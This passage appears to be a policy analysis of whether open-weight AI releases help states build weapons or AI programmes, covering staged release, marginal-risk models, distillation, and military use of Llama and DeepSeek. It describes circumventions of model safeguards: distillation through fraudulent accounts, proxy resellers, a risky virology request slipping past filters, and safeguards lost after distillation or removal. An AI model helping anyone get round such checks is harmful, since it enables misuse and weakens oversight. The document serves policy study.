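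CSIS asked whether restricting open models would be more like restricting nuclear exports or like the old American controls on encryption. The encryption controls failed, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe how knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and free software until the government largely gave up in 2000. A near-frontier model is more like nuclear technology before it is published, because few organisations can make one and a government knows who they are, but after publication it is more like encryption software. Any control on weights therefore has to apply before release, and in every country with a capable developer.

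### What could a developer do before release?

One option is *staged release*, in which a developer first offers the model on its own servers and publishes the weights some months later. Özcan and colleagues go further, proposing that openness depend on evidence that the developer can manage the risks. During those months, the developer could see how people try to misuse the model, which nobody could observe once the weights were out. But a six-month delay makes little difference to a weapons programme that lasts a decade, and another developer may publish a similar model in the meantime.

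*Testing before release* is more justified for open models than for closed ones because open weights can't be withdrawn once published. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of giving states dangerous help, which would do 100 units of harm. Publishing it brings 20 units of benefit, or 15 if tests delay it by six months.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
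| Publish at once | 20 − 0.10 × 100 | 10 |
| Test first, and catch every dangerous model | 0.90 × 15 | 13.5 |
| Test first, and catch half of them | 0.95 × 15 − 0.05 × 100 | 9.25 |

Delaying a model's release can be right even when immediate release looks worthwhile, but only if the tests are good. Current tests measure little of what a state's experts could do with a model, or of what its engineers could add with further training. They are also mostly voluntary, and Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Tech Policy Press published an argument against a ban and for closing this gap by requiring developers of open models to reduce foreseeable risks.

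*Giving defenders access first* makes most sense for cyber operations. A company that maintains widely used software could use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Google AI agent that found a serious flaw in the SQLite database engine in July 2025. Attackers already knew about the flaw, but it was repaired before they could use it. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that AI-run attacks have so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems. Early access doesn't help a hospital that doesn't install the repairs. It also helps less in biology, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing software.

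*Removing hazardous training data* leaves the rest of the model usable and can survive some further training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment by the research group EleutherAI and AISI, found that small models trained without text on biological threats still lacked that knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. A state could train on far more, since Singapore's language team used at least 100 billion tokens. It could also give the model the missing documents in its prompt. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, because attacking software takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot's cuts made little difference to hacking ability.

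The case for unrestricted release is strongest when similar models are already public, because withholding one would then deprive mostly honest users. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. A small country that can't afford a closed model, or fears losing access to it, could defend its networks with an open one. The objection is that the first model released with a new ability has no public equivalent yet, and nobody can undo the release if the developer has misjudged the risk.

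Export controls on open models would effectively end open release. As Just Security explains, developers would have to check who their users were, which they cannot do if anyone can download the file.

### Would American open models keep others from depending on China?

Many American politicians now treat the shortage of competitive American open models as a security problem in itself. In a joint report with the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and recommends building an American alternative. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

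The argument is that most governments will never train a frontier model and will build on whatever is free. Another article in Just Security warns that if American developers stop publishing model weights, those governments will turn to Chinese models and Chinese progress will continue anyway. Hedlin (2026) adds in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open models a national priority.

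This is a reasonable argument about influence, but a weaker one about dangerous capabilities. The House committee compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which cost billions of dollars to remove. A downloaded model ties its user less closely to the supplier, since it can run without any contact with its developer. For the same reason, a government that switched to American weights would be no easier for Washington to restrain, because its cyber unit could use either kind offline.

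American models could still reduce the risk if they were better tested and trained on more carefully chosen data, and if enough states chose them over models built with less care. But a state that wants a model for an attack can pick whichever one suits it, even if safer ones are available.

To win users from Chinese models, an American open model would also have to be about as good as the best Chinese one. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is almost three months further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American release that only matched Kimi would add little to what states can already download. One that surpassed it would win more users, but would also give every state, including hostile ones, a stronger model sooner.

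## Would states get the same capability without the release?

A release matters only as far as it gives a state something it could not have got another way. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a method for assessing *marginal risk*, the extra risk from open models compared with closed models and older technologies such as web search.

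Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus, but not check whether the same information was already on the internet.

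In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, partly because they knew of no attacker who had used one successfully. Models have become far better at hacking since then, so that judgement is out of date, though their method still applies.

Few researchers have applied the method fully. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how much risk open models add over closed ones as an unanswered question.

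### Building or stealing an equivalent

A state could train its own model, but few have the chips and engineers to get near the frontier. For most states, doing so would be very slow, if possible at all.

A state whose spies copy the weights of a closed model gets everything a release would have provided, without having to train the model itself. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists theft and leaks among the ways around a restriction but gives no figure for how often they succeed. Leaks are easier to document than thefts, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. In early 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later.

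A state that can steal model weights from a well-defended AI company probably has other good ways to get the same capability. The risk of theft is therefore a stronger reason to think withholding weights may fail against a leading power than against a small one.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of problems, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a company's model if it hides its identity.

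Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, says that distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

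Experts disagree about how much of Chinese labs' progress comes from copying US models. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation and pointed to Moonshot's technical innovations, but this was several weeks before the agencies published their evidence. Some of the agencies' details are also puzzling. For example, they list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so this could be true only of later versions. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot distinguish copied progress from home-grown progress.

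A state can use distillation directly only if it has a laboratory able to train the new model. But Chinese companies publish many of their weights, so other states can benefit without distilling a model themselves. In Anthropic's experiments, the original model's safeguards did not carry over to the new model, and distillation could help the new model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects.

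Chinese substitutes for American models partly depend on the models they replace. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish the abilities China develops itself from those it derives from the United States, and ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. If Kimi derives much of its ability from Claude, restricting access to Claude would eventually weaken Kimi.

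Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. It could have missed some, but the contrast with its publicly available models suggests that restricting access to a closed model can block distillation. Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent distillation if anyone can buy access to the model's outputs. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* argues that the United States probably can't stop it.

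### Buying access through a middleman

A state that needs only a model's answers can use a closed model under a false name. Proxy services known as "transfer stations" open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then resell access.

Anthropic found one such service with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Claude to write, in about an hour, a grant application for a state-associated disease laboratory. The proposed research, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's filters let the request through. Over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most of these efforts were ordinary civilian science.

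Some access is legal. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed serving Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three companies as linked to the Chinese military. American rules blocked direct access to only a few of the most advanced models.

For secret work, access through a provider is a poor substitute for weights, because the provider can watch and ban its users. But some states accept that risk. A group that Anthropic connects to Russian espionage used Claude to run phishing campaigns, rebuild malware that security software had detected, and sort stolen data. The group targeted more than 20 organisations. A release would have given it more privacy, but it was already getting plenty of help without one.

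### Waiting for a rival's release

The easiest way for a state to get the same capability is to wait for another developer to publish a similar model. Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, less than four weeks after foreigners regained access to Claude Fable. Francis (2026), who runs an AI company, called the K3 release "a stunning blow" to American regulation, because K3 performed about as well as Fable on benchmarks and came with no monitoring.

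K3 could replace Fable for many purposes, but probably not for hacking. The American government had restricted Fable because of its potential as a cyber weapon, and British and American testers rated K3 significantly below the newest models in that area.

Rankings can also change with the test. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Kimi ranked fourth in the world on one index, but after the index's publisher added harder software and research tasks in October, K3.1 Pro ranked twelfth. A model that is a close substitute for answering questions can still be a poor one for long, independent work.

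### How much does a release add?

Commey combines all these routes in a simple model. If a developer withholds its weights, a state finds an adequate substitute at some unknown time, with the same chance of finding one in every short period. The rate λ (lambda) measures how quickly this tends to happen. If λ is 0.2 a year, the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.2, or five years.

If we divide *t* years into *n* short steps, the chance that the state finds nothing in one step is 1 − λ*t*/*n*. The chance that it is still waiting after all *n* steps is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches *e*^(−λ*t*) as the steps get shorter, where *e* is about 2.718.

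Without the release, the state therefore has the capability by year *t* with probability 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*). With the release, it has the capability for certain. Multiplying the difference by *q*, the model's usefulness to that state, gives

capability added by the release = *q* × *e*^(−λ*t*)

The table uses *q* = 1. The first two rates are Commey's, one for sophisticated adversaries and one for ordinary defenders such as software maintainers. The last is an illustrative rate for a state with few other ways to get the capability.

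| User | Rate λ | Average wait for a substitute | Added at one year | Added at two years | Added at five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated adversary | 0.95 | 1.1 years | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary defender | 0.70 | 1.4 years | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Poorly connected state | 0.20 | 5 years | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

After two years, the release helps the poorly connected state more than four times as much as it helps the sophisticated adversary. Leading powers would probably have found something equivalent by then, so a release helps them least, even though the debate usually focuses on them.

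This holds only if the poorly connected state can use the model. If it has so few chips that the model is a fifth as useful to it, the release adds 0.13 at two years, slightly less than the adversary's 0.15. States with chips and engineers but few other ways to get a good model, such as a fairly industrialised country under sanctions, should gain most. There may be few such states, since sanctions often restrict chips too.

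The rates for separate routes add up, so closing one route lowers the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adversary's rate of 0.95 consists of 0.45 from distillation and 0.50 from everything else. If American companies blocked distillation completely, a release would add 0.37 at two years instead of 0.15. Better protection of closed models therefore makes the decision to publish weights matter more.

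All these rates are assumptions. Commey's list of unmeasured quantities includes the time sophisticated actors need to find a substitute. The model also treats access as all or nothing, whereas a state might have a tool that finds software flaws but can't carry out a whole attack. And it assumes that states find substitutes independently, although a rival release reaches all of them on the same day.

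The model measures access to a tool, not whether a government starts or completes a weapons programme. Commey does not conclude that release is preferable. Withholding a model puts defenders at a disadvantage if adversaries find substitutes faster than they do, but publishing it also helps attackers who had no other route, and nobody can undo the release.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for selected defenders in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. With a wider range of assumptions, keeping the model closed was best in 32%. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to test, so they are not the probability that each policy is right.

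### What if every developer reasons this way?

Open releases can together raise the odds that states build dangerous capabilities, even if each developer is right that, with so many substitutes available, its own release makes no difference.

Suppose the poorly connected state would find a substitute on its own at a rate of 0.2 a year. Suppose also that five developers are working on equivalent models, and each would publish at a rate of 0.3 a year. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as Commey's.

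| Developers that withhold their weights | State's total rate | Chance that it still lacks the capability after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7 | 3% |
| One | 1.4 | 6% |
| All five | 0.2 | 67% |

If one developer withholds its weights, the odds change by less than three percentage points, so each developer can accurately call its own effect small. If all five withhold theirs, the odds change by 64 points, more than four times the sum of the separate effects. A marginal-risk analysis misses this combined effect when it compares one release with a world in which all the others go ahead. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve coordination problems between developers.

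Each release also raises the baseline against which later ones are compared. Ten releases that each add three points to the best available score add 30 points in total, although each looks minor compared with the last. Releases also help other developers. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Earlier releases may be part of the reason a developer can argue that someone else would publish anyway.

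Governments also can't rely on companies to weigh the joint effect. Commey points out that a company may publish more than is good for society if openness wins users or undercuts a competitor while misuse harms other people. A company that profits from selling access may withhold too much.

The developer's reply is still sound for a small company that can't influence Moonshot and whose model is no better than Kimi. It is much weaker coming from a government that can set rules for many developers.

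### When nuclear suppliers competed

Nuclear exporters once faced the same problem. In Gheorghe's account of the nuclear market, a supplier that insisted on strict safeguards risked losing the contract to a less careful rival. Competition also lowered prices, which left buyers with more money for military work.

India exploited the competition among suppliers. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to supply a research reactor, the head of India's atomic programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials then deliberately left the Americans unsure whether the Soviet Union had made an offer. Britain, worried about losing out to France and the United States, provided the design for India's first reactor. India got better technology and easier terms, and kept its imported facilities outside international safeguards.

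Gheorghe also says American firms played a key role in India's first reprocessing plant, help that Kroenig's list of sensitive nuclear assistance omits. If she is right, India relied more on foreign suppliers for its 1974 test than the list suggests.

American officials at first tried to keep nuclear technology to themselves. When other countries began selling it, the officials decided they could influence the market better by joining it, which was part of the reason for Atoms for Peace. Supporters of American open models now make a similar argument about China.

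After India's test, the United States and the Soviet Union together created the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Gheorghe describes it as a cartel because its members agreed on common rules and stopped undercutting each other on safeguards. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, and only two between 1975 and 1990.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the first period was almost twice as long as the second. The rate fell from about one new nuclear state every four years to one every eight. The seven states in the first period also include the United States, which invented the bomb and so could not have bought it from another country. But sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, which is more direct evidence that the suppliers' agreement worked. Each exporter could have argued that its customers would buy elsewhere, but by acting together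 the exporters made that much harder.

An agreement to withhold the weights of the most dangerous models would be more fragile than an agreement among nuclear exporters. A nuclear exporter outside the group could supply a few customers over many years, but one developer outside an AI agreement could supply every state in a day. Open models are also already free and come with few enforceable conditions, so states don't need to make developers compete to offer better terms.

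Such a cartel would need both the United States and China, and Gheorghe expects cartels of this kind to fail when rivalry between great powers is intense. The superpowers cooperated in 1975 because their relations had improved and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Commey notes that the American and Chinese governments now both have policies that promote open models.

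## Do free models make states more or less willing to start their own programmes?

As long as the US and Chinese governments both promote open models, other governments can expect more free releases. A free model can make a government's own programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, but it may also give the government enough of what it wanted that the programme is no longer worth starting.

### How one release can push both ways

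Under the rule used earlier, a government starts a programme if the chance of success times the benefit exceeds the cost (*p* × *B* > *C*). Suppose a government values its own military AI system at 400 units, and a programme to build one would cost 100 and have a 20% chance of success (all invented numbers). The expected benefit is 80, which is less than the cost, so the government doesn't start.

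A developer then publishes a near-frontier model. The government's engineers could use it to write code and find mistakes, which raises the chance of success to 30%. The expected gain rises to 120, so the programme is now worth starting.

But the government can also use the free model directly. If the model supplies 60% of the benefit, a programme would add only the remaining 160 units, and 30% of 160 is 48. The government doesn't start the programme, even though it would be more likely to succeed than before the release.

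If *f* is the share of the benefit that the free model supplies, the condition becomes

*p* × *B* × (1 − *f*) > *C*

| Situation | Chance of success | Benefit a programme would add | Expected gain | Starts at a cost of 100? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No release | 20% | 400 | 80 | No |
| Release helps the programme | 30% | 400 | 120 | Yes |
| Release also supplies 60% of the benefit | 30% | 160 | 48 | No |

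In this example, the release leads to a new programme only if the free model supplies less than a sixth of the benefit. Lower costs raise that threshold, but if the model supplies 60% of the benefit, even halving the cost to 50 would not quite justify a new programme.

The share *f* depends heavily on what the programme is for. If a government wants its own general-purpose AI, a free model is nearly the same product, so *f* may be high. If it wants a nuclear weapon, *f* is zero, because a downloaded model doesn't deter an invasion. The release can only make a nuclear programme more attractive, though perhaps not by much. If the chance of success rises only from 20% to 21% because fissile material is scarce, the expected gain is 84 and the government still doesn't start. Biological weapons are similar, except that a model may help more with the work.

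A state can use a downloaded model to improve its hacking without starting its own programme. Free models could therefore reduce the number of states that build their own AI while increasing the number that can use AI for attacks.

### Proof that a cheap programme can work

A release can make a government more or less willing to start its own programme by changing how likely it thinks the programme is to succeed. In *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario about Europe's future in AI, European policymakers seize on DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that a small, clever effort could match the large American AI companies.

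Grogan makes a similar argument in earnest. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive projected that training a frontier model would cost $5 to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. R1 came out in January 2025 with a reported training cost of under $6 million, and its developers published the techniques behind it.

DeepSeek's $6 million figure makes a national programme look easier than it is, because it leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and salaries. A government that relied on the figure might start a programme and then run out of money. The open weights made R1's abilities credible, since anyone could test them, but the cost claim came from DeepSeek's technical reports.

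Later, the scenario concludes the opposite, that Europe has no cheap shortcut to the frontier. Kaltheuner, who criticises its recommendations at length, objects that the reasoning depends on a chain of uncertain assumptions. The scenario is also fiction, so it can't show how many governments changed their plans because of R1.

### Does a release alarm a state's rivals?

A published model should cause less alarm between neighbouring states than a secret programme or a gift from a great power. Unlike a reactor sale, which gives one state something its neighbour lacks, the model is available to both on the same day, and each can test the model the other has downloaded. However, the state with more chips gains more, and neither can see what the other has trained its copy to do.

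Fear of a rival raises the benefit of a programme. In the example above, a programme would add only 160 units once the free model was available. If the rival's army started using the same model, the government might value getting ahead of the rival at another 200 units. The programme would then add 360 units, for an expected gain of 108, and the government would start it after all.

Frequent releases also make a lead less valuable by shortening it. Suppose a programme costs 100 units and has a 30% chance of producing a lead over a rival worth 50 units a month. If the lead would last two years, the expected gain is 360 units. If open models would let the rival catch up in four months, the expected gain is only 60 units, less than the programme costs.

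This reasoning has not slowed the leading powers. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes aggressive export controls and hundreds of billions of dollars in planned investment to the belief that whoever gets far enough ahead in AI will gain a decisive advantage. If that were true, a four-month lead might be enough. Asia Society disputes this belief, arguing that AI has no clear finish line and that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

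An open release can also intensify the rivalry between states. *Dependence Day?*, a paper from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, describes American restrictions as partly an attempt to prevent another shock like the release of DeepSeek's R1. But Washington was worried about China's progress, which a closed Chinese model of the same quality would also have revealed, though perhaps less convincingly.

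### The fear of being cut off

The best-documented motive for national AI programmes is the fear of losing access to someone else's closed model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, which Graylin and Rosenwasser describe as the first US export controls applied to an AI model instead of to chips.

Four days later, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that he gave the unreliability of foreign partners as a reason. A French presidential candidate compared the cut-off to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, linked the cut-off to defence, saying that the most capable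 models were already going into drones and cybersecurity.

The concern continued after access returned in July. In October, Britain's Council for Science and Technology urged the government to develop an AI sovereignty plan and warned that the country could end up as merely a valuable customer (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

These statements show what politicians feared, but they are weaker evidence that the cut-off created new programmes. The European Commission presented its plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity on 3 June, nine days before the order, and a group including the arms manufacturer BAE signed up to build a British model called Lumen Sovereign on 8 June, four days before it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*.

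Such projects were already common. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) counted about 135 government-funded projects in 46 countries as of 1 July. The June order was less than three weeks old, so most must have begun before it. Kerry considers distrust of American technology, companies and government a leading motive. As acting commerce secretary in 2013, Kerry saw a similar reaction to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, when Germany's chancellor called for a "European internet". The June order probably strengthened a motive that many governments already had.

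Much of the diplomacy that followed aimed to regain access to the American models. President Macron used the G7 summit to explore access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Austria urged the EU to consider hosting Anthropic within its borders, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). A government that only wanted a reason to build its own model would have had little interest in either.

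### Do open weights calm that fear?

Open weights reduce a government's fear of being cut off, because no other government can switch off a stored copy. Suppose a closed model would provide 80% of what a government wants from AI, but has a one in four chance of being unavailable when needed. On average it would provide 60%, the same as a weaker open model that is certain to provide 60%. A cautious government might well prefer the open model, and would have less reason to train its own model than if it could only use closed ones.

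Several analysts saw this happening after the June order. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* describes European and Asian customers looking for less erratic suppliers, and says open models appeal to them because nobody can suddenly ban their use. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models could do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 did, but could not match the more powerful Mythos 5. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) predicted only a modest short-term loss for Europe, partly because open models were just months behind. The exception was some cyber defence, which needs the strongest models.

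The supply of new open models could also stop. Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy* cites a July Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had discussed limiting overseas access to the best Chinese models, including open ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 in September. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Washington might also restrict which Chinese models its allies can use. It would then control both an ally's closed models and the open ones meant to replace them. They advise governments to store the weights and keep enough chips to run them.

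The effect also depends on what counts as a national programme. Woodward and Rogoyski report that most countries adapt open models for local use instead of trying to match the frontier. About 70% of the projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Free weights probably lead to more of these cheap adaptations and fewer attempts to train a frontier model from scratch, so the total number of "sovereign AI" projects could rise even as frontier attempts fall.

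### AI latency as a middle course

In May 2026, Ward-Jackson and McBride proposed AI latency, a standby ability to build a good enough model. They reject building a complete European technology industry, which would cost an estimated $300 billion and take a decade, and simply adopting foreign AI, which would leave Europe with nothing to fall back on.

Participating countries would keep in practice at adapting open models and switching between suppliers, share computing power and datasets, and agree in advance what counts as a crisis, such as a sudden export restriction. Ward-Jackson and McBride compare this to NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They propose starting with a coalition of willing countries, each with a national centre of expertise, because waiting for all of Europe to agree could take too long.

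Japan's nuclear industry has been cited as the clearest example of latency. But nuclear hedging works only if others can see the capability and judge how far it is from a weapon. Both are harder with AI.

Other states can only partly see how capable a country is in AI. Data centres are visible, and a country can prove its engineers' skill by publishing a model they have adapted. Having a downloaded model proves little, since every other state can have the same file, and outsiders can't inspect a secret version. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons.

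It is possible to estimate how long a state would need to reproduce a known model. On the earlier assumptions, a country with 1,000 H200 chips would need about 80 days to repeat the main training run for the largest K2-Horizon model. That resembles breakout time, but a model as good as K2-Horizon may not be good enough in a crisis. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), lists as an open question how much computing and research it takes to reach important capability thresholds. It adds that a model may fail a task and then succeed when it has more computing power to reason with. Even a model's owner may therefore not know exactly what it can do.

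A newer AI model may outperform one from two years ago, whereas a nuclear bomb built to a 1945 design could still destroy a city. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching today's best model would take an eighth as much computing in two years. Over the same period, the cost of training a frontier model would rise six- to twelvefold if it kept growing at the rates they cite. A country could therefore come closer to matching today's best models while falling further behind the newest ones.

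How much a model's age matters depends on the task. In cyber operations, an old model may have to compete with an opponent's newer one, although Woodward and Rogoyski think routine defensive work doesn't need the best models. They call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". The physical problem of making a pathogen or a centrifuge doesn't get harder when someone releases a better model, so a copy that can solve it this year will still be able to solve it in ten years.

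The June cut-off was the kind of crisis Ward-Jackson and McBride had in mind, but foreigners regained access to Fable after only 19 days. A country with an open model ready could have used it during the cut-off, while training a new one would have taken far longer. The stored model and practice in switching are therefore the most useful parts of the plan in a short interruption, and the ability to train a replacement matters more if a cut-off lasts for years.

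Ward-Jackson and McBride also expect latency to help deter a cut-off. It could reduce the harm a cut-off would do, making the threat of one less useful. European governments could threaten to respond by building a rival model, but this threat would be less effective if they were going to build one anyway, because Washington would gain little by not cutting them off. AI Frontiers suggests other sources of leverage, including European data centres that American AI companies would need, and the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms in the chip supply chain.

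### Insurance is different from a weapons option

A state may hedge against losing its supply of AI, or to keep open the option of building a weapon. AI latency, as Ward-Jackson and McBride describe it, is a hedge of the first kind, so it resembles a stock of reactor fuel more than Japan's ability to build a bomb. A state that wants to keep its hospitals and tax offices running needs stored weights, chips and regular tests of the backup, but it doesn't learn how to attack a foreign network by preparing these.

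But both kinds of hedging use the same chips and many of the same engineers, and governments often pursue civilian and military aims together. On 2 December 2026, the British government named the first two winners of a scheme to support domestic AI companies. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) presents military and civilian purposes side by side. Defence can mean stopping drones or protecting networks, so the announcement isn't evidence of an offensive programme.

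A state hedging towards an offensive cyber capability would probably go further than keeping a backup system, for example by training models on practice attacks or collecting copies of its rivals' software. It could do this in secret, because inspectors would have no equivalent of enriched uranium to measure. A neighbour might therefore mistake a backup system for preparations to attack, and start a programme in response. Intelligence analysts made a similar mistake about states that were hedging towards nuclear weapons.

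Even a purely defensive programme can help other states if it publishes its results. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a British consortium plans to release the weights of a national model in late 2026. The supercomputer training it, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, so the British model is unlikely to add much to what Chinese developers already give away. A stronger European model could, and it could give another government a better tool for attacks if its safeguards were removed. Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that thousands of open models without their safeguards already circulate.

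## What have states done with open-weight models so far?

Some states have already put open models built by others to military use. Chinese military researchers were adapting Meta's Llama by 2024, and hackers linked to Russia used an open model in a live attack in 2025. But most of the public record is research papers, patents and tenders (requests for bids), which are better evidence of what armed forces want than of what they have.

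These kinds of evidence deserve different weight. A paper or patent shows that someone had an idea and perhaps tried it. A tender shows that a military unit wants to buy something, and a contract shows that it found a supplier. Evidence that soldiers or spies use a model in their daily work is rare.

### Llama in Chinese military research

The first well-documented case was ChatBIT, a model for answering questions about military intelligence. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that six researchers had built it on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama. Some of the researchers worked for the main research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They fine-tuned the model on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and did not say in their paper whether ChatBIT had entered service.

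The paper reported that ChatBIT outperformed models about 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, identifies the rival as Vicuna-13B, another small model built on Llama. So the researchers found only that a Llama model trained on military questions answered such questions better than one without that training. Two of their measures, BLEU and ROUGE, mostly measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer.

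The researchers themselves considered current language models too prone to inventing facts for direct use in intelligence work, according to *Artificial Eyes*, Haver's (2025) study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future.

Other Chinese projects stayed in simulation. Cheung describes how researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made the split-second decisions. This raised the second program's score in simulated air combat by 25 to 31%. Researchers at Norinco, a state arms company, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

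A closed model would have worked for much of this work. Haver found a June 2024 patent application in which another PLA institute proposed using OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 to sort political and economic news into a database. But a closed American model is far less suitable for secret material.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese military purchasing

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the first military procurement document Haver found that names DeepSeek dates from February. By late May, Haver had counted over 150 references to the company in the records of the PLA and China's defence industry, though some documents appear more than once.

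*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of separate documents about such use over six months. These are a tiny share of the roughly 4.5 million notices the PLA's purchasing site posts in that time, at about 25,000 a day. DeepSeek was still the clear favourite among AI models. A Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and only one naming Alibaba's Qwen.

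*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gives the best account of what the PLA wants these models for. McFaul and Bresnick, who wrote it, work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and have read thousands of PLA documents. In August 2025 one PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate texts, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of uncrewed vehicles, and a third wanted it for propaganda and "psychological attack".

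In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research using "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. If so, the laboratory still depended partly on American weights.

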